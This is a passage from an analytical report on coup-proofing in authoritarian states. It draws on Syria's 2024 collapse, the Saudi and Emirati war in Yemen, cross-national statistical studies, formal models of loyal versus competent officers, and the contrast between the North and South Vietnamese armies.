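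Bashar al-Assad succeeded his father in 2000 and faced an uprising in 2011 that became a civil war. He relied on the Republican Guard, the Fourth Division, which his brother Maher dominated, and the intelligence services. Most regular divisions consisted largely of Sunni conscripts, whom he did not trust to fire on Sunni towns. The New Arab reports that commanders largely confined these conscripts to their bases to prevent mass desertion, and that militias linked to Iran did most of the fighting. The army was therefore much smaller in practice than on paper, and a few reliable units had to rush from one front to another. By 2015, the government had lost much of the country. *Syrian Continuity* (Phenomenal World, 2025) describes how it slowly recovered territory with Russian air support and fighters from Hezbollah, the Lebanese movement that Iran backs.

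On 27 November 2024, a rebel coalition led by Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, an Islamist group that controlled part of Syria's north-west, began an offensive towards Aleppo. The coalition met only limited resistance, according to the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London (IISS, 2025). It took Aleppo within days, Hama on 5 December and then Homs. By 8 December, the rebels had taken Damascus and Assad had fled to Russia.

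Observers have offered several explanations for the Syrian army's collapse, but the causes are hard to separate because they all came together in autumn 2024. Belhadj Klaz (2024), in *The Collapse of the Syrian Regime*, blames the intelligence services for the army's disintegration. The Middle East Forum commentary says that after 2015 Bashar al-Assad took his father's preference for Alawite commanders to a dangerous extreme. Syria Revisited's *The Slow Collapse of the Syrian Army* points to years of decay and weak command at every level, even though the army greatly outnumbered its opponents on paper and had spent years reorganising.

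Poverty and exhaustion were at least as visible. Inflation had cut a conscript's pay to the equivalent of a few tens of dollars a month, and some men had served for many years. Assad ordered a 50 per cent pay rise on 4 December, after Aleppo had fallen. The New Arab reports that the rebels generally treated surrendering soldiers humanely, which made surrender much safer than fighting.

Assad had also lost most of his allies' support. Russia was concentrating on Ukraine, Iran was short of money, and Israel had killed most of Hezbollah's senior leaders that autumn.

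Coup-proofing alone cannot explain why Assad's army collapsed in 2024, because the army had the same basic structure in 2016, when it was winning. The loss of foreign support fits the timing much better. But the army had also been losing in 2015, before Russia's air force arrived and before the currency had lost most of its value. Coup-proofing probably explains why Syria needed foreigners to do so much of its fighting, and their departure explains why the army collapsed when it did. Low pay and fatigue sped up the collapse, but low pay cannot fully explain it, because the favoured units also gave way, although their men were better off than ordinary conscripts.

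Coup-proofing in Syria achieved its main aim almost until the government fell. Sayigh (2024), in *Anatomy of a Military Fall*, asks why Assad's armed forces failed to act, unlike those of Egypt, Libya, Algeria and Sudan. Generals in Egypt in 2011, and in Algeria and Sudan in 2019, pushed out unpopular presidents and preserved their own militaries. Syria's generals might have saved something the same way, but Assad's system had made it very hard for them to organise against him, and the army disappeared along with the government.

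Syria's new government has had to build an army from the groups that won. In *An Army of “Sons of the Regions”*, Khaddour (2026) describes the reorganisation as an emergency measure to keep the country from breaking apart, and warns that the army's diffuse structure on the ground may later reinforce the country's divisions.

### Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates

Saudi Arabia has two armies. The regular army belongs to the defence ministry and has its main bases near the borders. The National Guard has its own budget, commanders and American training mission. It recruits heavily from tribes with old ties to the royal family, and it protects the cities, the oilfields and the dynasty. For decades, different branches of the family controlled the two forces, and each branch could check the other. Abdullah, later king, took charge of the Guard in the early 1960s and eventually passed it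 to his son Mutaib, while his half-brother Sultan ran the defence ministry for nearly fifty years.

Before Yemen, the Guard's best-known battle was at Khafji, a Saudi border town that Iraqi troops entered in January 1991. Guard units and Qatari tanks retook it in about two days, with heavy American air and artillery support. Their first assault was confused, but they fought. A counterweight force can evidently fight in a war when the enemy is already inside the country.

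In March 2015, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) led a coalition into Yemen's civil war against the Houthis, an armed movement that had seized the capital. The Saudis fought mostly from the air. On the ground, they mainly defended their own border, where small groups of Houthi fighters repeatedly overran outposts, captured vehicles and filmed the results. Saudi Arabia also sent National Guard units to the border and paid Yemeni and Sudanese troops to do much of the fighting there. It had one of the world's largest military budgets but never attempted a major ground advance with its own army.

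The Emirates did more with fewer people. In the summer of 2015, an Emirati armoured force landed at Aden, a port in southern Yemen, and helped Yemeni fighters drive the Houthis out of the city and the surrounding provinces. In April 2016, Emirati officers organised the Yemeni force that retook the port of Mukalla from al-Qaeda. The Emirates also stayed in the war after a missile strike on a base in Marib province killed more than 50 of their soldiers in September 2015, on the worst day in the country's military history. They withdrew most of their troops in 2019, after it had become clear that the coalition would not win.

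Foreigners held some unusually important posts in this force. Mike Hindmarsh, a retired Australian general, commanded the Presidential Guard, which did much of the Emirati fighting in Yemen. The Emirates also hired Colombian veterans, and news organisations reported in 2015 that several hundred of them had gone to Yemen. A foreign commander has no tribe or family in the country and no plausible claim to rule it, so the ruler can choose him for ability with much less risk. Contract soldiers are useful for the same reason. But the ruler has to keep paying them, and they can leave, either by choice or because their own governments order or persuade them to.

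The contrast between the two countries fits the idea that divided control weakens an army, but several other differences could explain it. The Emirates sent a few thousand troops for limited operations alongside motivated local allies, whereas the Saudis had to hold a long mountain border against an enemy who could choose where to attack. Emirati special forces had also spent years with the Americans in Afghanistan. The Emirates had their own guard close to the ruling family, too, and used it as their main fighting force.

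A later change in Riyadh might have provided a better test. In November 2017, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who was already defence minister, had Mutaib dismissed and detained, ending the old division between the branches of the family. Houthi raids across the border continued, but by then the crown prince had little reason to risk a large ground war, so his troops never fought a battle that would have shown whether unified control had improved them.

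## How strong is the statistical evidence, and what else could explain the defeats?

Scholars may have chosen to study Iraq and Egypt because their defeats are famous. Comparisons across many countries can show whether coup-proofed armies generally fight worse or whether these two were unusual. Such comparisons need a numerical measure of coup-proofing, which is hard to produce because a ban on brigade exercises or a general's fear of reporting bad news leaves few public records.

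### Counting rival armies

The most common measure counts the ground forces that could fight one another in a coup and weights them by size. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011), in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99*, used an index of this kind. If s is each force's share of the country's total armed personnel, then:

score = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

A country with a single army scores 1, and a country with three equal forces scores 3. An army of 75,000 and a guard of 25,000 have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, so they score 1 / (0.5625 + 0.0625), or 1.6. Among the dictatorships that Powell examined for 1971 to 2011, the median score was also 1.6 and the highest was 5.6.

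The index excludes unarmed services and maritime police because they could not retake a palace. It includes some forces that rulers did not create to stop coups, although Powell notes that most of these forces have some role in doing so.

Personnel numbers are a poor guide to the threats a coup plotter faces. In 1980, Iraq had about 200,000 regular soldiers and 250,000 men in the Popular Army, which gives a score of about 2 if one ignores the much smaller Republican Guard. The Popular Army, a barely trained militia, accounts for almost all of that score. Adding the two Guard brigades, which a plotter would fear most, would hardly change it.

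The index also leaves out the promotion, training, command and information practices that Talmadge studies. When Saddam reformed his army after 1986, he changed all four but kept his forces under separate commands. By enlarging the Guard, he may even have raised Iraq's score while the army was getting better.

Other researchers count recent coups, assuming that a country with several has bad relations between soldiers and government. Narang and Talmadge (2018), in *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War*, point out that this method gives the United States and Iraq the same rating in 1991. Neither had had a recent coup, but Iraq had avoided one because Saddam had purged anyone who might have carried it out.

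A newer approach treats coup-proofing as a hidden trait and estimates it from several observable indicators. *Coup-Proofing: Latent Concept and Measurement* (2023) does this for 76 countries between 1965 and 2005. Combining indicators should reduce the error from any single bad one, but the estimate will still miss practices that none of them captures.

### Results from battles and wars

Pilster and Böhmelt compared pairs of attackers and defenders in wars between states. They measured performance by the number of attackers killed for each defender killed, so an attack in which 600 attackers and 300 defenders died would score 2. *Coup-Proofing and Civil War* (Sudduth 2016) reports their finding that this ratio rose as the attacker's coup-proofing increased relative to the defender's.

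Comparing the two sides is a strength of the design, because a badly run army can still do well against a worse one, as Iraq did against Iran in 1988. The design's main weakness is its narrow measure of coup-proofing. Interstate wars were also rare in this period, and Arab armies fought Israel or the United States in several of the largest, so other distinctive features of those armies could affect the result.

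An earlier analysis, Biddle and Long's *Democracy and Military Effectiveness* (2004), covers more of the twentieth century. It began with 381 battles fought since 1900, of which 223 had complete enough records for its statistical models. Attackers that had had more coups than the defender in the five years before the war suffered about 50 per cent more casualties for each enemy casualty, after allowing for numbers, weapons, education, democracy and culture. (The 50 per cent figure is converted from a coefficient of 0.399, assuming the models used natural logarithms.) When the defender had had more coups, the attacker did somewhat better, but that difference could easily have been chance.

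The battle records are poor. Military historians checked 159 entries in an early version in 1984 and judged 67 per cent of them wrong. The US Army then revised the data, but Biddle and Long still found that 6 of the 33 entries they checked were off by at least a fifth. They corrected those six and argue that random errors are more likely to hide a real relationship than to create a false one. This is right as long as the errors are unrelated to a country's politics. A more serious limitation for this report is that they measured coups rather than coup-proofing, which is meant to prevent coups.

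Narang and Talmadge tried to solve that problem by collecting more direct information about armies in the interstate wars of the past century. They asked thirteen questions about each country, such as whether an intelligence service watched the regular army and whether soldiers had recently repressed dissent. They compared the answers with whether the country won or lost. States that coup-proofed, or whose armies had a large role at home, were substantially less likely to win, even after Narang and Talmadge controlled for regime type and material strength.

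Chicago Policy Review's *Healthy Civilian-Military Affairs* reports that armies that excluded officers for reasons other than merit were about three times as likely to lose as armies that did not. Every army in the first group lost within six months, which probably means that the group was small. The paper also found that armies with a significant part in domestic administration lost nearly three times as often as the others.

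Neither political indoctrination nor the presence of paramilitary forces had a significant effect on who won. This seems to conflict with the findings of Pilster and Böhmelt, who measure coup-proofing by rival forces. Both results could be correct, since a paramilitary force might raise an army's losses without changing the outcome of the war, and recording whether such a force exists is different from recording how large it is. But the disagreement is a reason to put more weight on how rulers choose and train officers than on how many armies they keep.

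Victory is also a crude measure of fighting ability. Fewer than a hundred interstate wars have taken place since 1900, and they differed in many ways besides the armies' politics. Researchers also know who lost each war, which could influence how they judge ambiguous cases of favouritism.

### An experiment and a map

A 2018 laboratory experiment tested whether fear of losing power is enough to make leaders choose worse commanders. Participants belonged to groups that fought a simulated war every round. The leader chose one of several generals to fight the war. The generals differed in their chance of winning and in whether they came from the leader's own subgroup. Everyone benefited from a victory, and the leader also received a bonus for staying in office. In some groups, a general could attempt a coup, which had a fixed chance of success. In others, leaders faced elections or could not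 lose their position.

Leaders who faced coups were more likely to pick a loyal general over a better one. In a second version, where generals gained experience by fighting, these leaders were more likely to rotate them. They did both even though war was certain and everyone knew the odds. This is evidence against the idea that rulers weaken their armies only when they misjudge the foreign threat or disagree with their generals about it.

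Because the experimenter assigned the political conditions, poverty or culture cannot explain the difference between the groups. But the rules of the game fixed how much a weaker general would reduce military performance. The experiment therefore supports the claim that fear of a coup changes whom leaders appoint, but it cannot measure how much those appointments matter in a real battle. Its participants also played for small stakes, whereas a dictator who appoints the wrong general may lose office and be executed.

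National averages may hide large differences within one army. *Capital gains* (2026) starts from the view that government troops fight less well farther from the capital, and argues that the size of this effect depends on how heavily the ruler counterbalances. Quinlivan's account of guards suggests that the decline should be steeper under a ruler who fears a coup and keeps his best units near the palace. A single national score would average those guards together with the neglected divisions on the border.

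Distance is hard to interpret, though, because supply lines get longer, roads get worse and the local population may be more hostile even when the ruler trusts his officers. The most useful comparison is therefore between countries where distance creates similar problems but rulers guard against coups to different degrees.

### Poverty, schooling and Soviet methods

Poor countries tend to have more coups, and they also have trouble running modern armies. They may buy tanks but lack the mechanics or spare parts to keep them working, and badly educated recruits take longer to learn to use complicated weapons. Money alone does not solve this. In the mid-1930s, Fascist Italy spent more on defence than Britain, France or the United States, but its industry could not keep up, and it entered the Second World War with obsolete tanks and aircraft.

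Biddle and Long found that armies from better-educated societies did better in battle. Adding income per head to their model removes the effect of education, which suggests that schooling was partly a proxy for wealth. Coups still predict worse performance. Poverty is therefore an important cause of military weakness, but it does not fully explain the relationship between domestic politics and losses.

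Saudi Arabia is an imperfect example of a rich country with a weak army, because oil lets a state buy excellent weapons without first developing the factories and technical schools that usually come with a high income. Iraq and Egypt are more useful for separating military performance from economic development, since their armies improved within a few years, much faster than their economies or schools could have changed.

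Soviet influence is another possible explanation for the defeats, but some evidence counts against it. The Soviet Union armed and advised Egypt, Syria and Iraq. Its methods relied on detailed plans and gave junior officers little freedom, so Arab armies may have learned to fight rigidly. But Egypt used Soviet weapons and a detailed plan to cross the Suez Canal in 1973, as did Iraq in its victories of 1988. The Iraqi divisions at Mosul were defeated despite American training.

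The poor quality of Soviet equipment, which better leadership would not have changed, explains some defeats better than coup-proofing does. In 1991, American tank rounds pierced Iraqi T-72 tanks from as far as 3,700 metres, while Iraqi rounds fired from within 500 metres often failed to damage American tanks.

### The cultural explanation

Kenneth Pollack's *Armies of Sand* (2019) makes the fullest case that culture explains the defeats. He argues that upbringing and schooling in Arab societies have encouraged deference to authority and discouraged people from acting without instructions, so junior officers seldom improvise, manoeuvre or report mistakes honestly, whatever their ruler does. Pollack accepts that political interference damaged many Arab armies, especially their senior leadership, but he thinks it explains less of the junior officers' failures.

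To separate these causes, he looks for armies outside the Arab world that had one of the supposed handicaps. North Korea and Cuba used Soviet methods, South Vietnam had a highly political officer corps, and Chad was very poor. In his view, none of these armies showed all the weaknesses he finds in Arab ones. This is a sensible test, but a few cases can't settle the argument, because the armies also differed in their enemies, their allies and how much their soldiers cared about the war.

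The statistics at first seem to support Pollack. Biddle and Long used the main religion of each side as a rough indicator of culture. Their model explained about 8 per cent of the variation in losses without these indicators and 42 per cent with them. Israeli attackers suffered less than half as many casualties per Arab casualty as one would otherwise expect.

Israel was the only Jewish state in the data, and it fought only four Arab states and a Palestinian force. Anything else unusual about Israel, such as its reserve system or its air force, would look like an effect of culture. Biddle and Long call culture a promising candidate rather than a conclusive finding. The effect of the Israeli–Arab pairing also stops being statistically significant when the analysis controls for income per head.

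Culture does not easily explain why the same army gets better, as Iraq's and Egypt's did. Pollack can reply that detailed scripts helped these armies work around their shortage of initiative but did not remove it. Neither army became good at improvising.

A lieutenant may wait for orders because he learned deference at school or because his ruler punishes officers who act alone, and his behavior looks the same in either case. To separate the two causes, researchers would need an Arab army that had trained for many years without political restrictions. Iraq relaxed its restrictions for only about two years and never removed all of them. Its rigid performance in 1988 therefore does not show that culture was the cause, although culture may also have contributed.

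### Strong enemies

Many of the best-known defeats came against unusually strong opponents. Israel beat Egypt and Syria, and the United States beat Iraq twice. Henderson and Bayer (2018), in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, found that states with greater military capabilities were more likely to win their wars, whether or not they were also richer or more democratic. Some coup-proofed armies might have lost to the same enemies under any ruler.

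Libya's war with Chad is a good counterexample. Sudduth describes how Muammar Gaddafi promoted officers for their ethnic and religious ties, rotated them often, built a large parallel security force and restricted joint training. His army then performed badly against one of the poorest countries in the world, although Chad had French help. Iraq's slow invasion of a disorganised Iran in 1980 is a similar case.

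The wars that happen are also an unrepresentative sample of those that could have happened. Powell (2014) argues in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* that coup-proofing reduces both a ruler's need to start a foreign conflict and the army's ability to fight one. Coup-proofed states might therefore appear in the data mostly when a stronger enemy attacks them, which would exaggerate the harm from coup-proofing. Or they might start wars only against very weak neighbours, in which case the data would understate the harm.

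Rulers can also compensate for weak armies. Sudduth reviews research on the years 1970 to 2001 which found that coup-proofed states turned to alliances and to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons as substitutes. Such a state may have a terrible army and still avoid defeat, so studies of who won will understate the damage coup-proofing does to armies.

### Weak regimes and reverse causation

The same problems can make a regime both afraid of coups and bad at war. Gassebner and colleagues tested 66 proposed causes of coups in 164 countries between 1952 and 2011, using more than three million combinations of variables. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence stood out. Each could also leave an army short of money, experienced officers or public support, so coup-proofing and defeat might be correlated even if coup-proofing did no harm.

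Defeat can also lead to coup-proofing, because a ruler who has just lost a war has good reason to fear angry officers. Saddam, for example, added more controls after his defeat in 1991. This effect is less clear while a war is still going on. In *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, Talmadge and Piplani (2016) found that long interstate conflicts reduce the risk of a coup, and they argue that such wars close off many of the ways elites plot. Fighting a war therefore may not generally make a ruler more vulnerable to his army.

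Scholars disagree about whether the most vulnerable rulers coup-proof the most. Most think they do, but Sudduth finds in *Coup Risk, Coup-Proofing and Leader Survival* that leaders become less likely to begin coup-proofing as the risk of a coup rises. A purge might provoke the officers it targets, so a ruler may have to wait until he is secure enough to attempt one. If that is correct, heavy coup-proofing is often a sign that a ruler has already gained some control, and regime weakness alone cannot explain why coup-proofing is associated with defeat.

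Fear of a coup may also harm an army when the ruler imposes none of the usual restrictions. *Rulers and Generals* argues that an autocrat cannot credibly promise a dismissed general a safe retirement, and that this keeps generals from using their expertise in battle. A commander who expects execution after a failure might avoid a risky attack even if he is talented and his troops are well trained. Some of the damage that statistical studies attribute to rival forces or favouritism could therefore come from the threat of punishment.

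The best evidence against the argument about weak regimes comes from changes within a single country. Iraq had the same ruler in 1986 and 1988, and he loosened his controls before the army improved. General state weakness cannot easily explain that sequence, though Iran's exhaustion complicates the comparison.

### Do the measures prevent coups?

A ruler might accept a worse army in return for safety. Powell's (2012) doctoral dissertation, *Coups and Conflict*, concludes that coup-proofing effectively prevents coups. According to Sudduth, Powell found that countries with large paramilitary forces relative to their armies had fewer coup attempts and fewer successful coups, but the effective number of rival military organisations made no difference.

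Böhmelt and Pilster (2015), in *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes*, found that coup attempts were least common at moderate levels of counterbalancing and more common at both extremes. A second force may discourage plotters, while a fourth or fifth may threaten so many officers' budgets and careers that some attempt a coup. Böhmelt and Pilster found no relationship between counterbalancing and whether an attempt succeeded, but De Bruin finds that counterbalancing makes success less likely, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*.

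Counts of separate armies, like the one Pilster and Böhmelt linked to heavier battlefield losses, have no consistent relationship with coups. Some rulers may therefore be weakening their forces by keeping extra armies that give them little protection.

Holger Albrecht raises similar doubts about the Middle East in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*. Coup attempts there became much rarer after the late 1970s, but rulers often raised officers' pay, created new guard units and expanded their security agencies at around the same time, so it is hard to credit any one measure. The rulers who survived longest also had the most time to adopt these measures, which may make the measures look more protective than they were.

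Albrecht and Eibl found that the best way to prevent a coup in the region depends on whether senior officers or lower-ranking combat officers are behind it. Captains and colonels can lead coups too, and a palace guard and a generous budget for the generals may do little to deter a captain who can't support his family.

Rulers' fear of skilled officers has some basis. War on the Rocks' *Training the Man on Horseback* argues that American military training can give foreign officers prestige and connections that help them stage a coup. Plotters need others to believe they will win, and a respected officer is more convincing. This supports Talmadge's view that rulers have reasons to limit their officers' ability even when they need it.

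Rulers who prevent coups may face more rebellions instead. In *Trading Coups for Civil War*, Powell (2014) argues that African leaders strengthened the forces that protect them from coups while neglecting the regular armies that fight insurgents. In later work on 107 dictatorships, Powell finds that this problem depends on the risk of a coup. For an otherwise typical country scoring 3 on the index of rival forces, the estimated chance that a civil conflict would begin in a given year was 1.5 per cent at the baseline coup risk. It rose to 2.7 per cent when the predicted coup risk was 10 per cent, and to 5.8 per cent when it was 20 per cent.

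These figures fit the idea that rulers who fear a coup keep their best troops at home. They are weaker evidence about how those troops would fight, because Powell measured when rebellions started, and the rebels may have been responding to the same political crisis that made a coup likely.

### The strongest and weakest links

In the usual account of these defeats, fear of a coup leads to political controls, the controls lead to poor performance in battle, and poor performance leads to losing the war. The link between controls and poor performance has the best support, especially for operations in which several units must act together. Documents and recordings show how specific restrictions disrupted specific Iraqi operations, and Iraq and Egypt both fought better after loosening some controls. The studies of battle losses also support the link, although they measure coup-proofing badly.

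The link between poor performance and losing the war is the weakest. A bad army can still win if it has allies, chemical weapons or an even worse enemy, and a good army can lose to a much stronger one. Narang and Talmadge found that coup-proofed states lose more often, but they had relatively few wars to compare and could not rule out every other weakness those states shared as the cause.

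## Have any rulers had armies that were both loyal and competent?

North Vietnam's army promoted able officers, trained them hard and never attempted a coup. South Vietnam's army came out of the same French colony and shared much of the same culture, but it sidelined able officers, seldom trained and overthrew its president in 1963. So some dictators can avoid the harm that coup-proofing does to an army. Anyone who proposes machines as a way to avoid the trade-off between loyalty and competence should compare them with the human armies that avoided it, as well as with Saddam Hussein's.

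Political scientists have tried to explain such differences with formal models, in which a ruler and an officer each do whatever serves them best. They can use these models to work out what an officer would gain from disloyalty, and therefore what might keep him loyal, but not to prove how real generals think.

### The adviser who knows when to switch sides

Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin published *Dictators and Their Viziers* in 2011. Gehlbach, a political scientist who is working on a successor to it, calls it the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, a dictator decides how able a vizier, or chief adviser, to hire. An enemy then threatens the dictator, and the vizier chooses whether to serve the dictator or betray him. A more able vizier is better at judging how strong the enemy is.

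In a simplified version, let w be what the adviser gets for staying loyal, B what he gets from a successful betrayal and p the chance that the betrayal succeeds. If a failed betrayal leaves him with nothing, he switches sides when

p × B > w

In an invented example, B is 100 and w is 50. Half of all enemies are strong and would win 80 per cent of the time with the adviser's help, and the other half are weak and would win 10 per cent of the time. An adviser who cannot tell them apart sees an average chance of 45 per cent, so betrayal is worth 45 to him, which is less than w, and he stays loyal. An able adviser recognises the strong enemies and joins them, because betrayal is then worth 80. The ruler would have to pay the able adviser at least 80 to keep him, but the other only 45.

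The dictator therefore hires someone less competent than he could. He does not hire a complete fool because, as McMahon and Slantchev explain in their summary of the model, a man who cannot recognise a weak enemy will waste resources on it. Threatening to execute traitors does not solve the problem, since the dictator can carry out the threat only if he survives.

One of the two authors later called it a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), meaning that it shows roughly how things work but is poorly suited to precise forecasts. It also fits court advisers better than generals, because competence in the model means reading the political situation, whereas a general also has to beat the enemy. McMahon and Slantchev object that if a bad adviser makes the enemy more likely to win, saving money on his loyalty becomes much less attractive.

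### Officers who would inherit the war

In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler chooses how able his general is, which social group the general comes from and how many resources the army gets. The general then stays loyal or attempts a coup. Either way, whoever is in charge afterwards still has to face a threat from outside the government, such as a foreign army or a rebellion.

The general's decision depends on four quantities (the letters here are simpler than the paper's):

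- **p** is the chance that a coup would succeed.
- **q** is the chance that his army would defeat the outside threat.
- **b** is the value of his position under the present ruler, on a scale where 1 is ruling the country himself and 0 is death or prison.
- **c** is the cost of attempting a coup.

A loyal general keeps b if his army beats the threat, so loyalty is worth q × b. A plotter has to win twice, first against the ruler and then against the threat, so a coup is worth p × q − c. The general stays loyal when

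q × (p − b) ≤ c

A graver threat lowers q, which makes the left side smaller, because there is less to gain from seizing power if the enemy will probably take it soon afterwards.

Suppose the general's army has a strength of 9 and the ruler's own defences have a strength of 1. In the model, the chance that a coup succeeds is then 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. Let b be 0.25 and c be 0.3, the values McMahon and Slantchev use in their graphs. If the foreign enemy has a strength of 3, q is 9 / (9 + 3), or 0.75, and the left side is about 0.49, which is more than c, so the general attempts a coup. If the enemy has a strength of 21, q falls to 0.3 and the left side to about 0.2, which is less than c, so the general stays loyal.

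When the ruler and the general both know how serious the threat is, the ruler in this model always hires the most capable general he can find. He prefers one from a privileged group, because such a man already has a high b. If the general would still be tempted to stage a coup, the ruler gives him fewer resources instead of replacing him with a worse commander. No coups happen in this version of the model, but the army may have too few resources to meet the threat it faces.

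Coups occur when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. A ruler who thinks the threat is probably small arms the general lightly, which protects the ruler from a coup but is disastrous if the threat turns out to be large. A ruler who expects a large threat arms the general well, and if the threat is in fact small, the general is free to use his strong army against the ruler and attempts a coup. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups become more likely because of uncertainty about how serious the threat is, not because of its seriousness in itself.

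This argument assumes that the threat is the same whoever governs, but officers may believe that they are losing because of the ruler. McMahon and Slantchev mention Mali, where the soldiers who overthrew the president in March 2012 still had to deal with a rebellion by Tuareg fighters. Within weeks, the rebels held the northern half of the country. But the soldiers had overthrown the president largely out of anger at how he was running the war, so the threat helped to cause the coup.

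The model also leaves out most of the harm that Talmadge describes. McMahon and Slantchev assume that the ruler has already done whatever he can to guard against a coup, and that these measures do not affect how well the army fights. They acknowledge that some measures, such as making it hard for commanders to coordinate, might weaken the army.

McMahon and Slantchev test their claim about competence on Iraq. If Saddam tolerated able generals only because Iran was dangerous, he should have got rid of them after 1988. They identified 27 men, besides Saddam, who had served in the high command in 1987 or 1988. In the first few years after the war, 19 of them kept their posts or won promotion. Two had died, two had retired and the fate of four is unknown. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept 76 per cent of those still alive.

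This helps correct the story that Saddam purged his successful generals as soon as the war ended, but it covers only the top of the army and stops in 1990 or 1991. A frightened ruler may worry more about a popular division commander, who directly controls tanks, than about a chief of staff in Baghdad.

### The army that stands aside

An army can also betray a ruler by standing aside during an uprising, as Egypt's generals roughly did in 2011. Paine argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly for this reason. A competent army often survives a change of regime, so it has less reason to save the ruler.

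In his model, the ruler chooses between a competent army and a personalist one, whose fortunes depend on him. A movement from outside the regime then challenges him, and the army can fight it, attempt a coup or stand aside. Let p be the army's chance of defeating the movement, s the value it places on keeping the present ruler and t what it could expect under the new rulers. If the army fights and loses, it keeps only a fraction g of t. It prefers fighting to standing aside when

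p × s + (1 − p) × g × t ≥ t

A personalist army expects nothing from the new rulers, so its t is 0 and it never gains by standing aside. A competent army may be useful to any government, so its t can be quite high.

In an invented example that leaves out coups, a competent army would win 80 per cent of the time and a personalist one 50 per cent. The challengers are moderates who would treat professional officers well, so t is 0.5 for the competent army, and g is 0.4. The competent army then fights only if s is at least 0.575. If s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that army fights 42.5 per cent of the time and the ruler survives 34 per cent of the time. The personalist army always fights, so with it the ruler survives 50 per cent of the time, more often than with the competent army.

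If the challengers are revolutionaries who would shoot or imprison most officers, so that t is only 0.1, the competent army fights 88.5 per cent of the time and the ruler's chance of survival rises to 71 per cent. He then prefers the competent army, provided the movement is also strong. Even a poor army can usually beat a weak movement, so against one the ruler has little reason to take the risks that come with able officers. Paine concludes that rulers put competence first only in narrow circumstances, when a radical movement threatens everyone at the top of the regime.

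Paine's *Supporting Information for “Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma”* proves that when officers expect to fare badly under the challengers, the risk of a coup falls as the outside threat grows, jumps at the point where the ruler switches to a competent army, and then falls again. A researcher looking for a steady relationship between threats and coups could easily miss this pattern.

In *Crafting the Dictator's Military*, an earlier version of the model, Paine writes that threats from non-revolutionary movements do not create a trade-off between loyalty and efficiency, because the personalist army has so much more reason to repress these movements that it also does so more effectively. This result concerns domestic repression and gives no reason to think such an army would fight well against a foreign one.

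Syria in 2024 is a hard case for the model. Assad had filled his best units with men who expected to lose everything if he fell, but they gave way too. Perhaps the rebels' humane treatment of prisoners led even these men to expect better treatment if the regime fell. Soldiers who are loyal because they fear the enemy can stop fighting when the enemy offers decent terms.

### North and South Vietnam

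Talmadge chose the two Vietnams because they were similar in many ways that might otherwise explain how their armies behaved. Both were poor, rural and authoritarian, and in both, politicians interfered constantly in the army. The South arguably had more reason to build a good one, since the North meant to conquer it. These are some of the differences she found between 1954 and 1975:

| | South Vietnam | North Vietnam |
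|---|---|---|
| Promotion | In 1957, the chief American adviser reported that efficient officers were losing their posts | Party membership helped a career, but military skill came first |
| Training | In the first half of 1969, 66 per cent of manoeuvre battalions did none, and 4 per cent did a month or more | Small and large units practised realistically, and military training usually took priority over political classes |
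| Command | The palace gave orders directly to corps and divisions, and the marines, rangers and airborne troops each had a separate chain of command | Commanders made the decisions in combat, with the party's political commissars subordinate to them |
| Information | Informers filled some headquarters, and some generals hesitated to plan operations with their own staffs | Units talked to their neighbours and held meetings to discuss their own failings |

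A shortage of money or instructors does not explain the South's training record. The United States made training a priority and in 1966 proposed a six-week refresher course for every South Vietnamese infantry battalion. Only a few battalions took it, and their commanders showed little interest.

South Vietnam's rulers had good reason to fear coups. Ngo Dinh Diem, who led the country from 1955, had inherited many officers from the colonial army he had opposed. In 1954, the head of that army had boasted that he could start a coup with a telephone call. Officers attempted a coup in 1960, two pilots bombed the presidential palace in 1962, and in November 1963 generals overthrew Diem and had him killed. Nguyen Van Thieu, who was president from 1967, had taken part in plots himself. Tran Van Don, another general, later said that Thieu kept good men out of leading posts because he feared they would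 mount a coup. If Don was right, competent officers did make a ruler less safe, contrary to McMahon and Slantchev's model.

North Vietnam had no history of coups. Many of its leaders held high rank in both the party and the army, so a general who overthrew the party would have been attacking an organisation he helped to run. The regime built a police state that also watched officers, but designed it mainly to prevent popular uprisings, limit foreign influence and silence moderates inside the party.

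The most interesting evidence comes from the South's own 1st Division, which was stationed near the northern border, where communist attacks were heavy and American protection was weaker. It was too far from Saigon to be much use for staging a coup or stopping one. Thieu's government put it under Ngo Quang Truong, an officer known for tactical skill and lack of interest in politics. Truong picked battalion commanders on their records and held regular, realistic exercises. Talmadge judges the resulting division almost indistinguishable from North Vietnamese units.

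The 1st Division had not always been loyal. Between 1964 and 1966, several of its commanders sided with Buddhist and student protesters against the government. Truong led the airborne troops who put the protests down, so he had proved his loyalty before he got the command. His appointment looks more like a search for one of the few men who were both loyal and competent than a choice between the two qualities, and it was to a post where a mistake would be less dangerous.

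Nationalism and the North's long war against the French also helped its army. Talmadge replies that the 1st Division trained and promoted well without unusual nationalism, and that the North spent the late 1950s bringing order to a disorganised movement under a divided leadership. Her first reply is stronger. Nationalism may also have helped partly in the way she describes, by making a coup against the North's leaders hard to justify.

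Her comparison explains how the two armies were organised. The war's outcome is poor evidence about their organisation, because by 1975 the South had lost its American troops and much of its American aid. The alliance may also have done some harm earlier, because a ruler who expects Americans to stop an invasion has less reason to take risks with his own officers.

### Parties, privileged groups and bribes

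A strong ruling party gives officers something to lose because it controls their careers. It also has procedures for choosing the next leader and spreads power among enough people that killing one man is not enough to take over the state. Research that Talmadge cites finds that one-party states are better at sharing power credibly and winning over possible opponents. They can therefore use more of their armed strength against foreign enemies. She mentions China's victories in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962 as possible examples.

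Party rule alone is not enough to produce an army that is both loyal and competent, however. The party also seems to need the power to restrain the ruler. The Soviet Union had one of the strongest parties in the world when Stalin purged his officer corps in 1937–38, but he dominated it so completely that it could not protect officers, or its own leaders, from him. The army that emerged is one of Talmadge's examples of coup prevention at its most damaging.

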